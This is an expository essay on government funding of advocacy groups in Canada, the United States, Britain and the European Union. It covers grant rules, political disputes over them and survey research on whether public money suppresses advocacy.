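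The Court Challenges Program offers a rough test of Pal's argument. The federal government began paying for lawsuits over language rights in 1978 and added equality cases in 1985. It ended the program in 1992, restored it in 1994 and ended it again in 2006. French-speaking groups then sued, and in 2008 the government settled by promising a new program for language rights. Funding for equality cases did not return until 2017. The government acted sooner on language rights, which mattered more to national unity, as Pal would have expected.

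### The National Action Committee and the 2006 rule

Canadian women's groups founded the National Action Committee on the Status of Women in 1972 to press for the royal commission's recommendations. It had more than 500 member organizations by the late 1980s, and most could pay only small dues. In the mid-1980s the federal government supplied roughly two-thirds of its income. The committee got the leaders of the three main parties to debate women's issues on national television in 1984.

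In the 1988 election the committee campaigned against the free trade agreement with the United States, the central policy of Brian Mulroney's Conservative government, which funded it. The 1989 budget began cuts that reduced the committee's grant by about half over three years. The committee kept criticizing the government and in 1992 helped defeat its proposed changes to the constitution. In the late 1990s a Liberal government moved the Women's Program from operating grants to project grants, which left the committee without steady money for rent and salaries. By the mid-2000s it had largely stopped working. The loss of money was probably not the only cause, because the committee had also been through bitter disputes over race and leadership, and governments of both parties had become less interested in what it wanted.

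Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006 and went further. According to The Tyee (2015), that September they cut $5 million over two years from Status of Women Canada, the agency that by then ran the program. On October 3 the minister, Bev Oda, announced that the program's $11 million grant fund would no longer pay for advocacy, lobbying or research projects, as Carastathis (2006) reported in *New cuts and conditions for Status of Women Canada*. The government also removed "equality" from the program's objectives, and in November it said it would close 12 of the agency's 16 regional offices.

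Oda argued that the money should reach women directly. She said the offices had done "a lot of advocacy" and did not necessarily help individual women. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on the Status of Women that the women's organizations she had met all wanted concrete action. Most witnesses before the same committee objected to the new rules. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, one funded group described teaching women to take part in provincial budget consultations and meet their representatives. One participant later ran for office. The group had learned that this work no longer qualified for funding.

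The all-party committee recommended on October 31 that the government reverse both the cut and the new rules, according to Cavalluzzo's *Federal Cuts Will Affect Advocacy on Equality and Women's Rights*. The government restored the $5 million in 2007 but kept the rule. Dawn Lavell-Harvard, who led the Native Women's Association of Canada, told Global News that the rule had amounted to a "silencing" of the people who most needed advocates.

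A Liberal government made advocacy eligible for funding again on July 1, 2016. The minister, Patty Hajdu, said advocacy would ensure that the government's decisions were well informed (Status of Women Canada, 2016). But the change applied only to advocacy "within projects", so a group could include some lobbying in an agreed project. It did not restore the long-term operating grants that the National Action Committee had relied on. The program funded 593 projects over the next six years, according to Women and Gender Equality Canada's *Evaluation of the Women's Program*.

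### Taxpayers and sock puppets

Canadian women who disliked the National Action Committee had to help pay for it through their taxes, whereas critics of a private lobby can decline to donate. Some of these women formed REAL Women of Canada in 1983 to defend the traditional family. The Women's Program turned down the group's applications for years before giving it a small conference grant in 1989.

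In *Destroying Democracy* (1985), the economists James Bennett and Thomas DiLorenzo argued against public funding of advocacy in general. They quoted Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that forcing a man to pay for spreading opinions he rejects is "sinful and tyrannical". They argued that people who feel strongly about a cause can pay for it themselves. The Heritage Foundation's *Restoring Integrity To Government* added the fiscal objection that groups with federal money often lobby for more federal spending.

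The journalist Christopher Snowdon made a second argument in *Sock Puppets* (2012), written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. He accused official bodies of self-lobbying, which means funding groups to press for what those bodies already want. He started from public choice theory, which assumes that officials look after their own interests much as business owners do, often by seeking larger budgets and staffs. If such officials could choose which groups to fund, Snowdon reasoned, they would pick campaigns that they favored and voters did not, typically for higher taxes or more regulation, because popular causes need no help. Jack Walker's American survey had found a similar pattern among publicly funded groups.

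Snowdon's best evidence was a 2008 consultation on tobacco by Britain's Department of Health, which drew about 96,000 responses. One regional anti-smoking body, Smokefree North-West, supplied 49,507 of them, and three other groups supplied about 20,000 more, many on preprinted postcards or in prewritten emails. Snowdon calculated that groups funded overwhelmingly by the department had solicited at least 73 percent of the replies. Almost 98 percent of those who answered the question on plain cigarette packaging favored it, compared with 43 percent of the public in a survey that year by ASH, a charity that campaigned for such measures. One of the groups, D-MYST, presented itself as the creation of worried young people, but SmokeFree Liverpool, a publicly funded body, had set it up and paid for it.

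He also thought the practice would outlast the politicians who began it. A party that funds friendly groups for a decade leaves behind what he called a "shadow state". The next government can keep paying its opponents, or cut them off and face protests from professional campaigners. Either way, he argued, public money becomes part of the contest between parties. He wanted charities to pay for campaigning entirely from private money and proposed abolishing unrestricted grants to them. He did not object to the state paying charities to provide services.

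Critics of such funding have often exaggerated its size. Bandow (1995), in *Paying for Other People's Politics*, put federal funding of American advocacy groups at $39 billion a year. A sum that large must have gone mostly to services, such as job training and health care, provided by organizations that also lobbied.

### What the critics left out

Andrew Purkis, a former civil servant who had chaired three of the charities Snowdon discussed, took the charities' side in a reply also titled *Sock puppets* (2016). He pointed out that taxes pay for many things some taxpayers detest, including nuclear missiles and badger culls. Bennett and DiLorenzo could object that paying for a missile is different from paying someone to argue for it, but governments also argue for their policies at public expense, through ministers' speeches and advertising. Purkis saw no reason why officials should always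 make the case themselves when a charity might do it better.

He also denied that the charities were puppets. Alcohol Concern attacked the British government's alcohol policy so loudly that it abruptly lost its grant. The example shows that a funded group can stay independent but can lose its funding as a result, which other charities presumably noticed. The National Action Committee's history supports both points.

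Snowdon's weakest step was to treat a lack of voluntary activism as a sign that the public does not care. Earlier in the same paper he had summarized Mancur Olson's explanation of why people often fail to organize for things they want. Polls are a better guide to public opinion than campaign membership, which is why Snowdon's comparison of the tobacco consultation with a poll works. The comparison shows a department helping to produce the replies to its own questions, which is much harder to defend than a grant to an independent charity with other sources of income.

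Defenders of grants also point out that businesses lobby with public help. Beginning in 1962, American companies could deduct the cost of lobbying on laws that affected them. In the early 1980s, a company paying the top corporate tax rate of 46 percent cut its tax bill by $46,000 if it spent $100,000 on lobbying. Congress ended most of this deduction in 1993, though companies can still deduct much of the cost of dealing with agency officials. Canadian businesses can still deduct the cost of making representations to governments about their business.

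Unlike a grant, a deduction is open to any profitable company, whatever it lobbies for, and no official decides which companies deserve it. The comparison therefore does little to answer Snowdon's complaint that officials fund their friends. It is a better answer to the complaint about unwilling taxpayers, who must make up the lost revenue whether or not they agree with the company. The deduction is also worth most to businesses with large profits, which Olson would have expected to organize without help.

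### Reagan's budget office and Circular A-122

In 1983 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the successor to the Budget Bureau, tried to stop federal grants from supporting advocacy, even indirectly. On January 24 it proposed to revise Circular A-122, the rules on which costs a nonprofit can charge to a federal grant. The proposal defined political advocacy to include most attempts to influence a decision at any level of government, whether by lobbying, litigation on behalf of others or appeals to the public.

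OMB said that nonprofits could still do all this at their own expense. But with minor exceptions, it would have refused to pay for staff, equipment or offices that a group also used for advocacy. A building would have become ineligible if advocacy took up more than 5 percent of its space. If a health charity's director spent a tenth of her time lobbying and the rest on a federal program, the charity could not have charged any of her salary to the grant. To avoid this, it would have needed a separate lobbyist with a separate desk and photocopier, which a small charity could rarely afford.

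The office argued that, besides saving money, the new rules would make it harder for the government to reward its supporters by choosing whom to fund. When a grant pays part of a group's rent, it said, the group has more of its own money left for politics.

The Defense Department and other agencies proposed matching rules for contractors, which brought the plan powerful opponents. In a February 3, 1983 memo, *OMB Proposed Rules on Political Advocacy by Government Grantees and Contractors*, John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later chief justice, wrote that it was possible to "defund the left" without alienating the military contractors TRW and Boeing, but that the proposals could defund the left and alienate the contractors too. Two weeks later Lyn Nofziger, a political adviser to Reagan, complained that the rules would hamper companies that White Houses had traditionally turned to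 for help in passing laws. In its published answers to common questions, which Roberts kept in the same file, OMB assured businesses that the tax deduction for trade association dues would not change.

OMB announced before the end of February that it would revise the proposal. The November version let groups separate lobbying costs from other costs in their accounts. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, approved of it in *Comments on Lobbying Amendments to OMB Circular A-122* (1983). Nonprofits and contractors still objected, and OMB made further changes before issuing the final rule in April 1984. The rule took effect on May 27, according to American Theatre (1984).

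The final rule covered lobbying rather than all political advocacy. A nonprofit could not charge a grant for trying to influence federal or state legislation or an election, but it could pay for lobbying with other money. The health charity could now charge the grant $45,000 of its director's salary and pay the other $5,000 from other funds. The rule remains in today's federal grant regulations. Its exceptions, as reproduced by LegalFix, include nonpartisan research and technical advice that a legislator requests.

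The Center for Effective Government concluded in *Roberts Documents Show Troubling Disregard for Nonprofit Rights* (2005) that the nonprofits may have owed their victory largely to the contractors. The center had helped lead the opposition under its earlier name, OMB Watch, so it had no reason to play down the nonprofits' part. In *How (and why) Congress twists its own arm* (1987), Bennett and DiLorenzo instead took the creation of OMB Watch as a sign of how important publicly funded lobbying had become.

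### The Istook amendment and the Constitution

Representative Ernest Istook, an Oklahoma Republican, revived the issue in the summer of 1995, while Senator Alan Simpson was challenging AARP. Istook's amendment to a House spending bill would have extended controls beyond a group's use of its grant, which the 1984 rule covered, to its use of its own money. An organization that spent more than about 5 percent of its nonfederal budget on political advocacy would have become ineligible for federal grants, with a tighter limit for the largest organizations. The amendment defined advocacy broadly enough to include some lawsuits and contacts with agencies. Because it applied to grants but not contracts, a charity could have lost its federal funding for activities that a defense contractor could continue.

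The House passed the bill with the amendment in August. Charities such as the YMCA and the Red Cross joined advocacy groups in opposing the amendment. The Senate would not accept it and negotiators eventually dropped it, but Simpson's narrower ban became law.

The Supreme Court allows the government to decline to pay for speech but not to penalize it. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Court held that Congress need not subsidize lobbying through tax-deductible gifts, partly because a charity could lobby through a separate affiliate. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government forbid abortion counseling within a family-planning program it funded. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule requiring groups that fought AIDS with federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court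 said the government could decide what its program paid for but could not use the grant to control what a group said outside the program. Under these decisions, the 1984 lobbying rule is fairly safe, but Istook's amendment would probably have been vulnerable because it would have punished groups for speech they paid for themselves.

### American grants since 2025

Conservatives had not given up on the original proposal. Capital Research Center's *Might It Soon Be "a Later Date"?* cited OMB's 1983 promise to try again "at a later date" and expressed hope that the time had come. On February 6, 2025, President Donald Trump told agencies to review their grants to nongovernmental organizations and align future funding with his administration's priorities. An executive order that August called for political appointees to review new grants and for terms that would let agencies end grants more easily.

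OMB proposed to turn these policies into binding rules on May 29, 2026. In 1983, the office had argued that the grant system should be neutral between political causes. This time, OMB (2026) complained that the previous administration had used grants to promote a "woke" agenda, and wanted agencies to design their programs around the current president's policies where the law allowed. The proposal includes new limits on charging lobbying, publicity and conferences to grants, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations* (2026).

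A provision that does not mention advocacy may matter most to advocacy groups. It would let an agency end a discretionary grant when it decided that the project no longer served the agency's priorities or the national interest. OMB defended this by comparing it to federal contracts, which the government has long been able to end for its own convenience. Grantees would receive notice of the term in advance and could recover their allowable costs up to the date of termination. But a group that can lose its grant whenever priorities change has a reason to avoid annoying the people who set them, even if it lobbies only with private money. The provision would generally not apply to money that Congress distributes by formula or block grant, which should protect most funding for the aging network and the block grant for community action.

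Opponents threatened to sue, and the proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then passed a temporary spending law, signed by Trump on September 2, that bars OMB from issuing the rule, or anything substantially similar, through December 11. The Senate vote was 90 to 6 and the House vote 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Those margins mostly reflect a wish to keep the government open. Agencies can still end grants under existing terms, which since 2020 have allowed termination when an award no longer serves an agency's priorities.

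In early December the rule was still blocked, but the block was about to lapse. Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide…* (2026) quoted Sam Berger of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, who wanted Congress to put "a whole range of guardrails" in its next spending bill. A campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the pending bills would extend the block. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, an association of biologists, said some agencies were writing parts of the rule into their own policies. The National Science Foundation had removed such provisions from its draft after reading the comments.

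A separate dispute, over student loan forgiveness, comes closer to the constitutional line. The Education Department forgives the loans of many people who work for governments and charities. A new rule would let it exclude the employees of some organizations. Cities and nonprofits have sued, arguing that the rule would punish employers whose advocacy or mission the administration dislikes. They were awaiting a ruling in June 2026, according to Purpose Possible's *Gov. Affairs* (2026). If they are right about its purpose, the rule would penalize groups through their employees, whether or not the groups had ever taken a federal grant.

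### Britain's clause and covenant

British governments had encouraged funded charities to campaign. In a 1998 agreement called the Compact, Tony Blair's government recognized charities' right to criticize policy whether or not they took public money. In a 2002 report, the prime minister's Strategy Unit urged the charity regulator to loosen its guidance on campaigning, and the regulator did so in 2004 and again in 2008.

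The Institute of Economic Affairs campaigned against the practice from 2012 to 2016, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Preventing the Government-Funded Charity Sector Lobbying Government*, a critical account. The institute has taken donations from tobacco companies, which had an interest in weakening anti-smoking groups, but this does not change the figures from the 2008 consultation. On February 6, 2016, the Conservative minister Matthew Hancock announced that new grant agreements would bar charities from using the money to influence Parliament, the government or regulators. He credited the institute's research and promised to end "the farce of government lobbying government".

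Within days 140 charity chief executives had written to the prime minister to object. Staff at a charity with a grant to run an advice service could have broken the clause by urging a minister to change a benefit form that was confusing thousands of people. Purkis thought it ironic that a free-market institute had helped to produce a "Whitehall knows best" policy that cut officials off from reports of such problems. Scientists feared that the clause would stop publicly funded researchers from advising on policy, and in April the government exempted research grants. It then suspended the whole clause days before it was due to take effect on May 1.

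In December 2016 the government replaced the clause with general standards for grants. These forbid a charity to spend grant money on paid lobbying or on petitioning for more funding, but let it share evidence and expertise as part of its agreed work. Like the American rule of 1984, they restrict only the use of the grant, not the charity's other income. Both governments had started with much broader restrictions and narrowed them after those affected explained what they would no longer be able to do.

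Keir Starmer's Labour government launched a Civil Society Covenant in July 2025 to replace the Compact. It again recognizes the right of charities and other civil-society organizations to campaign and protest, whether or not they receive government money. The covenant has no legal force. A charity that loses a grant after criticizing a minister can cite it in a complaint but cannot sue under it, and a later government could abandon it without Parliament's approval.

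## How the European Union came to fund civil-society groups, 1990–2021

In 1990, while Canada was cutting its grant to the National Action Committee, European women's organizations founded a lobby in Brussels with money from the European Commission. The Commission, the executive of the European Union (then the European Community), proposes laws and manages spending. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, pass the laws and set the budget.

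The Commission needs the Parliament and the Council to adopt its proposals, but it has no voters of its own to press them. *The Commission and Non-Governmental Organisations*, a discussion paper the Commission issued in January 2000, gives the fullest statement of its reasons for working with outside groups. The Commission argued that such groups could involve people in decisions between elections, speak for those whom officials seldom heard, report on whether policies worked, and run projects. It also hoped that networks of national groups would help to form a "European public opinion". This resembles Canada's interest in national unity, since an association that brought Danes and Greeks together gave both a reason to look to Brussels.

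The Commission also had a practical motive. It had few staff for the money it managed, and an official working on disability policy could not easily consult separate organizations in every member state. A European network could collect their views and give the Commission "one single interlocutor", in the words of a Commission document quoted in *The Power of the Purse* (Wilson 2017).

Wilson describes a case where such groups were useful allies. When the Commission wanted companies to register and test some 30,000 chemicals, the industry fought the plan. The environmental group WWF tested the blood of politicians, celebrities and three generations of 13 families, and published lists of the chemicals it found. The law passed in 2006. WWF had received more than €2.5 million from the Commission since 2003, and Wilson thinks this money was the main reason the campaigners could compete with the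 industry. But Greenpeace, which takes no government money, campaigned for the same law, so some campaign would have existed without the grants.

### Networks for people without lobbyists

The European Women's Lobby and the European Anti-Poverty Network both date from 1990. The European Commission had run small antipoverty programs since the 1970s, and it encouraged the charities and community groups it met through them to organize. The Anti-Poverty Network brought together national coalitions of these groups, and the Women's Lobby brought together national and Europe-wide women's associations. Both had small offices in Brussels and leaders elected by their member organizations. The Commission became the main funder of both.

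A community group in Lisbon could hardly have afforded to follow a draft law through Brussels on its own. Through a network, it could learn about the draft in time to object, and the Commission could learn how a policy was working in Lisbon. Like the American farm bureaus, the networks had local members, national bodies and an office in the capital. But they could not fund a lobby from poor people's dues, as the farm bureaus eventually could from farmers' dues.

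Networks also gained regular access to the Commission. By 2000, a platform of social-policy groups was meeting its officials twice a year, and the largest environmental groups were meeting the head of its environment department just as often.

National governments had less reason to welcome this. They were mostly responsible for social policy, and a network might call for a European antipoverty policy, which the Commission wanted but some governments did not.

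### Britain goes to court

In the mid-1990s Germany and Britain blocked a new antipoverty program in the Council, according to The Independent. The 1995 budget already contained money for the program, and the Commission decided to spend it on projects against social exclusion anyway. Britain's Conservative government sued. The Labour government that took office in 1997 continued the case, along with three others, including one about spending on older people. A minister told Parliament that an important budgetary principle was at stake (Hansard, 1997).

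On May 12, 1998, the European Court of Justice ruled for Britain in *United Kingdom v Commission (Judgment)* (1998). The judges held that a budget line did not by itself permit significant spending. The Union also needed a "basic act", a law authorizing the spending, and if the Commission thought a project was too minor to require one, it had to prove that the project was minor. The judges annulled the Commission's decision but let the projects keep their money, because the Commission had already paid out nearly all of it.

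The ruling affected far more than antipoverty projects. European Voice (1998) reported that the Commission had begun checking the legality of 900 budget lines and had temporarily stopped spending from some of them. Existing grants continued, but groups expecting new ones had to wait.

Until then, many groups had received operating grants because the budget mentioned them by name. Now a law also had to authorize the grants, and the Council had to agree to it. National governments thus gained more control over whether the Union could fund groups that might lobby them. The change resembled, on a smaller scale, the Green amendment of 1967, which gave American mayors a say over community action.

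The three institutions soon agreed on exceptions, which the European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement* (1998) describes. The Commission could fund a pilot scheme for two years without a basic act, and "preparatory actions" for up to three years while it drafted a proposal. Supporters of a new grant could therefore show that it worked before asking the Council for a law.

### The partnership paper and the treaty

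The European Commission published its discussion paper, *La Commission et les organisations non gouvernementales* (2000), when its relations with civil-society groups were poor. The previous Commission had resigned in March 1999 over allegations of mismanagement, and tighter financial checks were delaying payments. The sums had also become large. The paper put direct funding for the groups' projects at more than €1 billion a year. Most of it went to work outside the Union, including about €400 million for humanitarian aid. Social programs got about €70 million and education about €50 million.

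The Commission admitted that it did not know how much it was spending on groups' running costs. Operating grants had grown piecemeal, without common criteria, and some project grants were in effect covering running costs too. It proposed separate budget lines for operating grants, each with a legal basis and published criteria, such as how well a group represented people across Europe. It also promised to respect funded groups' right to express "frank, accurate and properly supported views" on their subjects.

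Its model was a program for environmental groups, for which the Council had adopted a legal basis in 1997. Other laws followed, including one the Parliament and Council passed in 2004 that named the European Women's Lobby as the recipient of an operating grant.

Some groups also wanted official advisory status, like the status the United Nations gives selected organizations. The Commission refused, saying it wanted to stay open to everyone. The groups had more success when they asked for a treaty article on dialogue with civil society. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since December 2009, requires the institutions to maintain an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with representative associations and civil society. The article does not mention money, so a group can cite it to request a meeting but not to claim a grant.

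### One grant, step by step

LIFE, the EU's environment and climate program, mostly funds projects, but it also gives operating grants to environmental groups. A 2021 regulation currently governs the program.

The European Commission's *LIFE Framework Partnership Agreement* (2026) requires applicants to be nonprofits that are independent of governments, parties and commercial interests, work mainly on the environment or climate, and are active in at least three participating countries. Each applicant submits two proposals. One, of up to 90 pages, outlines two years of work. If CINEA, the EU agency that runs LIFE, approves this outline, the group can sign a framework agreement, which makes it eligible for annual grants but does not guarantee any money. The other proposal, of up to 45 pages, sets out the first year's work program and budget, and needs at least 35 points out of 60 to pass. CINEA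 expects 30 to 35 groups to share €14.5 million a year, an average of about €415,000 to €485,000 each.

Applicants write their own work programs, so they have more freedom than a contractor whose customer specifies the job. But they know what the evaluators are looking for, and CINEA can ask for changes before signing. Since a political dispute over these grants, work programs may also no longer describe specific activities aimed at EU institutions or their staff. Groups may still lobby EU institutions and staff, but on their own responsibility.

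The European Commission's *LIFE Specific Operating Grant Agreements* (2026) explains how CINEA calculates the payment. If a group budgets €600,000 for staff, CINEA adds a flat 50 percent for rent, travel and all other costs, for a total of €900,000. The grant can cover 70 percent of that, or €630,000, which is below the annual ceiling of €700,000. The group has to raise the remaining €270,000 from other sources, such as members or foundations.

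CINEA normally pays 60 percent of the grant in advance, or €378,000 in this case, and settles the rest after the year ends. If the group spent only €400,000 on staff, its grant would fall to €420,000 and it would receive another €42,000. If it spent less than €360,000, it would have to repay part of the advance. The group must keep records of its work and staff costs, and if it obstructs an audit, the EU can exclude it from future funding.

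These conditions are harder on groups without savings. CINEA plans to sign the 2027 grants between February and April, but a grant covers the group's whole financial year. A group whose year starts in January must pay its staff for weeks or months before the advance arrives. The paperwork used to be heavier. In 2015 interviews, recipients told Wilson that they needed a receipt for every expense, and the Commission could audit them for up to ten years.

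Wilson built a mathematical model to explain why the Commission pays only part of the cost. A group usually knows better than the Commission how hard a campaign will be, so it may exaggerate the difficulty to get a bigger grant. In the model, the group benefits from the grant and from winning, but the burden of spending its own money rises with the square of the amount. Suppose, in units of €100,000, that winning is worth 1.75 to the group, an easy campaign costs 1 and a hard one costs 2. The Commission offers 0.5, a quarter of the cost of a hard campaign, and the group must pay the other 1.5. The group's net benefit is 1.75 + 0.5 − 1.5², or zero, so a group facing a hard campaign is just willing to accept. A group facing an easy campaign would also get zero from this offer, but it would get 1.75 − 1², or 0.75, by paying for the campaign itself, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

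The result holds only if the Commission's share is small. With the same numbers but LIFE's rate of 70 percent, a group with an easy campaign would get 1.75 + 1.4 − 0.6², or 2.79, by asking for the larger grant, so it would gain by exaggerating. At that rate, co-financing does more to ensure that a group has another source of support than to discourage it from exaggerating.

### A counterweight to business

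CINEA argues in *LIFE operating grants* that environmental groups help to "counter-balance the interests of other actors" in the EU. In practice, those other actors are largely businesses, which can afford Brussels offices without help.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen and the social scientist Joel Rogers developed a broader version of this argument in *Secondary Associations and Democratic Governance* (1992). They pointed out that laws and public policies already influence which groups form and how strong they become, so a government that gives no grants still affects who gets heard. They proposed an "associative democracy" in which the state would use subsidies and legal rules to help underrepresented people organize. It would also encourage groups to answer to their members and consider interests beyond their own. In return, the groups would supply information and help carry out policy.

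One danger is that officials will help the groups they like. Cohen and Rogers wanted elected legislatures to keep the final say, which offers some protection, though legislators also have favorites. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter suggested that citizens, rather than officials, choose which associations to support by distributing vouchers among them. The EU has left the choice to officials and evaluators, under laws that the Parliament and Council pass.

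Finance Watch is the clearest example of a group that lawmakers wanted as a counterweight to industry lobbying. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Parliament was rewriting the rules for banks, and its members heard from bank lobbyists far more than from anyone else. Twenty-two members from several parties called in June 2010 for an independent organization that could challenge the industry on technical questions. Bank customers and taxpayers collectively had a great deal at stake, but few of them would pay for an expert on capital requirements. Finance Watch began work in Brussels in 2011, with consumer groups and trade unions among its members and a former banker as its first head.

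Finance Watch's EU funding followed the route that the institutions had agreed on in 1998. It began as a pilot project and became a preparatory action, and in 2017 the Parliament and Council passed a basic act. This provided up to €6 million over four years, an average of €1.5 million a year, for Finance Watch and Better Finance, a federation of investors' and savers' associations. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, estimated in 2014 that the financial industry was spending more than €120 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. Even a quarter of that would be 20 times the two groups' combined annual grants.

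This comes close to what Christopher Snowdon calls self-lobbying, since members of the Parliament helped create a group that would lobby them. But he mainly worried that officials would fund campaigns in secret or pass them off as public opinion. The lawmakers behind Finance Watch were open about why they wanted it, and the banks had ample means to answer it.

### Who got the money

Wilson counted 1,911 operating grants that the Commission gave to 1,028 organizations between 2007 and 2013, averaging about €204,000 each. About two-thirds came from the department for education and culture. The environment department, whose grants have caused much of the later controversy, gave about 30 a year. On average, the Commission agreed to cover 47.5 percent of a recipient's budget, and recipients got grants for about two years.

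Between 2003 and 2007, groups in the older member states of western Europe got significantly more money from the Commission than those in central and eastern Europe, according to Beckstrand and Mahoney's (2011) study of 1,164 groups that it funded. The Commission's stated aims had suggested that most of the money would go to the weakest groups and countries. Groups organized at the European level also received more support than others, as did those that promoted a European identity, civic engagement or exchanges between cultures, which fits the Commission's interest in a European public. *Following the Money* (Mahoney and Beckstrand 2009), an earlier version of the study, found that the oldest and wealthiest members received the most grants and the most money. Ten countries, most of them formerly communist, had joined only in 2004, so their groups had had little time to learn the funding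 system.

Rosa Sanchez Salgado viewed the funding more favorably. In *EU funding has helped ensure underrepresented groups have a greater voice* (2014), she summarized a study of 87 organizations working on social issues, 61 of which received EU money. Those representing women, migrants and sexual minorities relied on it heavily, a few for as much as 80 percent of their income. Organizations that lived entirely on private contributions tended to consist of professionals or to have ties to a state or church. She concluded that without EU support, excluded groups would have had no representation in Brussels. This is hard to prove, but some of Wilson's interviewees said much the same. One recalled that when a cultural program ended, the organizations it had funded disappeared.

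Sanchez Salgado thought EU funding had many features of associative democracy, because recipients had to show they had a formal system of representation and members in many countries. The funding fits that model less well in its treatment of people who want the EU to have less power, who get almost none of the money. Sanchez Salgado found this unsurprising, since the treaties commit the member states to "an ever-closer Union". But governments made that commitment, and many of their citizens disagree with it. If the grants are meant to give a voice to people who lack one, poorly organized opponents of integration have as good a claim to them as poorly organized supporters.

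In *Why more needs to be done to help weaker organisations bid for EU funding* (2019), Michele Crepaz and Marcel Hanegraaff looked at applicants as well as winners, which earlier studies had not done. In 2016 they surveyed 290 organizations in the EU's public register of lobbyists. Of these, 172 had applied for EU funds since 2015 and 52 had succeeded. They found that a rich organization was almost twice as likely to win as a poor one, even after they allowed for differences such as the type of organization. A good record with past applications more than doubled the chances of winning. Poorer and less experienced groups were also less likely to apply at all.

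Richer groups can pay skilled proposal writers, and an understaffed Commission has less checking to do when it funds organizations it knows. Crepaz and Hanegraaff did not conclude that an elite controls the money. Their sample was small and covered project grants and businesses as well as operating grants for civil-society groups, so their findings apply more to EU funding in general than to a program like LIFE.

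Thomas Persson and Karin Edholm used a much larger sample of 7,889 organizations from the same register. In *Assessing the Effects of European Union Funding of Civil Society Organizations*, they found that the Commission supported underrepresented interests but also funded groups that were already overrepresented, which made participation more unequal.

*European union funding of interest groups* (2025), by Sanchez Salgado, Hanegraaff and Crepaz, used a survey of almost 2,500 organizations in eight countries and at the EU level. Rich and experienced groups were again more likely to get money, but so were civil-society groups, especially in policy areas that business dominated, and organizations whose members influenced internal decisions. Funding tilted less toward the older member states than earlier studies had found. These results are more favorable than Persson and Edholm's. They suggest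 that EU money shifts the balance somewhat from business toward civil society, but within civil society it favors groups that are already well established.

In 2019, Crepaz and Hanegraaff suggested that the Commission help weaker groups write applications and that it accept more risk when choosing among applicants. Both would take more staff time, and a shortage of staff was one of the reasons the Commission had originally wanted organized partners.

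## What studies found about the effect of public money on advocacy, 1995–2026

Alcohol Concern lost its grant after it attacked British alcohol policy, which shows that funded groups take a risk when they criticize the government. To learn how funded groups usually behave, researchers have surveyed thousands of organizations since the 1990s. American surveys have mostly found that publicly funded groups lobby as much as other groups, or more. European results are more mixed, and in interviews, leaders of groups in several countries have said they hold back.

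### Reasons to expect silence, noise or good manners

Many researchers began with resource dependence, the theory that an organization yields to whoever controls the resources it needs to survive. For example, a director whose grant is soon up for renewal may decide not to criticize the ministry that funds it. Government money can also reduce advocacy by taking up staff time, even when nobody fears losing a grant. Alexander, Nank and Stivers (1999) found that as nonprofits in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, took more government money, their staff spent more time writing applications and documenting need, and less on advocacy.

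A grant pays a group's salaries, which gives the group a reason to lobby to keep it. In San Francisco in the 1980s, Ralph Kramer and Bart Grossman watched nonprofits that wanted more public money pack a legislative chamber with hundreds of elderly or disabled clients. Officials found it very hard to drop a provider that could do this, and they often had few others to hire.

A group might also advocate as much as before but switch from marches to private meetings, because a private objection rarely embarrasses a minister. Researchers who counted only the amount of advocacy would then find no effect.

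### What the American surveys counted

Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, studied American nonprofits whose main work was not politics. In 1998, leaders of a national sample of 1,236 religious congregations answered questions about eight activities, including registering voters, lobbying and demonstrating. About 3 percent of the congregations received government money for social services. Of these, 59 percent had done at least one of the eight activities, compared with 41 percent of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for differences in size, religion, race and location, funded congregations were significantly more active on four measures and no less active on the others. Their odds of organizing a demonstration or march were more than three times those of unfunded congregations.

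Chaves and colleagues' other evidence came from interviews with the heads of nonprofits in Minneapolis-St. Paul. The interviews began with 229 nonprofits in 1980 and were repeated four times, the last with 156 in 1994. Among groups with public money in 1980, 35 percent lobbied over the next four years, compared with 13 percent of groups without it. Funded groups also lobbied more in every later period, although the gap between 1988 and 1992 was small (25 percent against 20). When the researchers controlled for each group's size, field and, where they could, earlier lobbying, three of their twelve estimates of funding's effect on lobbying were significantly positive and nine were indistinguishable from zero.

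The researchers concluded that government money does not suppress advocacy, but their data could have missed some kinds of suppression. They mostly recorded whether a group had lobbied at all, so a group that cut its visits from twenty a year to two would look unchanged. They also did not know what the groups had asked for, which may have been higher payments for their own services. Few of the organizations depended heavily on government money, which supplied more than two-thirds of income for only 15 to 20 percent of the Twin Cities groups and no more than 27 percent for any congregation. The sample also left out groups that existed mainly to advocate, like many that Canada's Women's Program funded. The researchers thought their findings would probably hold for such groups but had no data on them.

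Later American work mostly agreed. In 2000, the political scientist Jeffrey Berry surveyed nonprofits large enough to file tax returns and found no relationship between the share of a group's budget that came from government and how much it lobbied officials. Lu (2018), in *Fear the Government?*, combined 218 estimates from 38 studies and found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy. Lu wrote that the money may be "a weak catalyst, rather than an obstacle". Averaging many estimates reduces random error, but it cannot remove a bias that most of them share. Comparisons of funded and unfunded nonprofits share one because neither set is a random sample.

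### Active groups get more grants

Comparing funded groups with unfunded ones can mislead, because energetic groups are more likely to lobby and also more likely to hear about a grant and apply for it. Suppose a region has 100 active groups and 100 quiet ones, and a grant cuts any group's contacts with officials by a quarter, from 40 a year to 30 for an active group and from 8 to 6 for a quiet one. If 80 of the active groups and 20 of the quiet ones receive grants, the funded groups average 25.2 contacts a year and the unfunded groups 14.4. The funded groups' average is 75 percent higher, even though the grants reduced the number of contacts each of them made.

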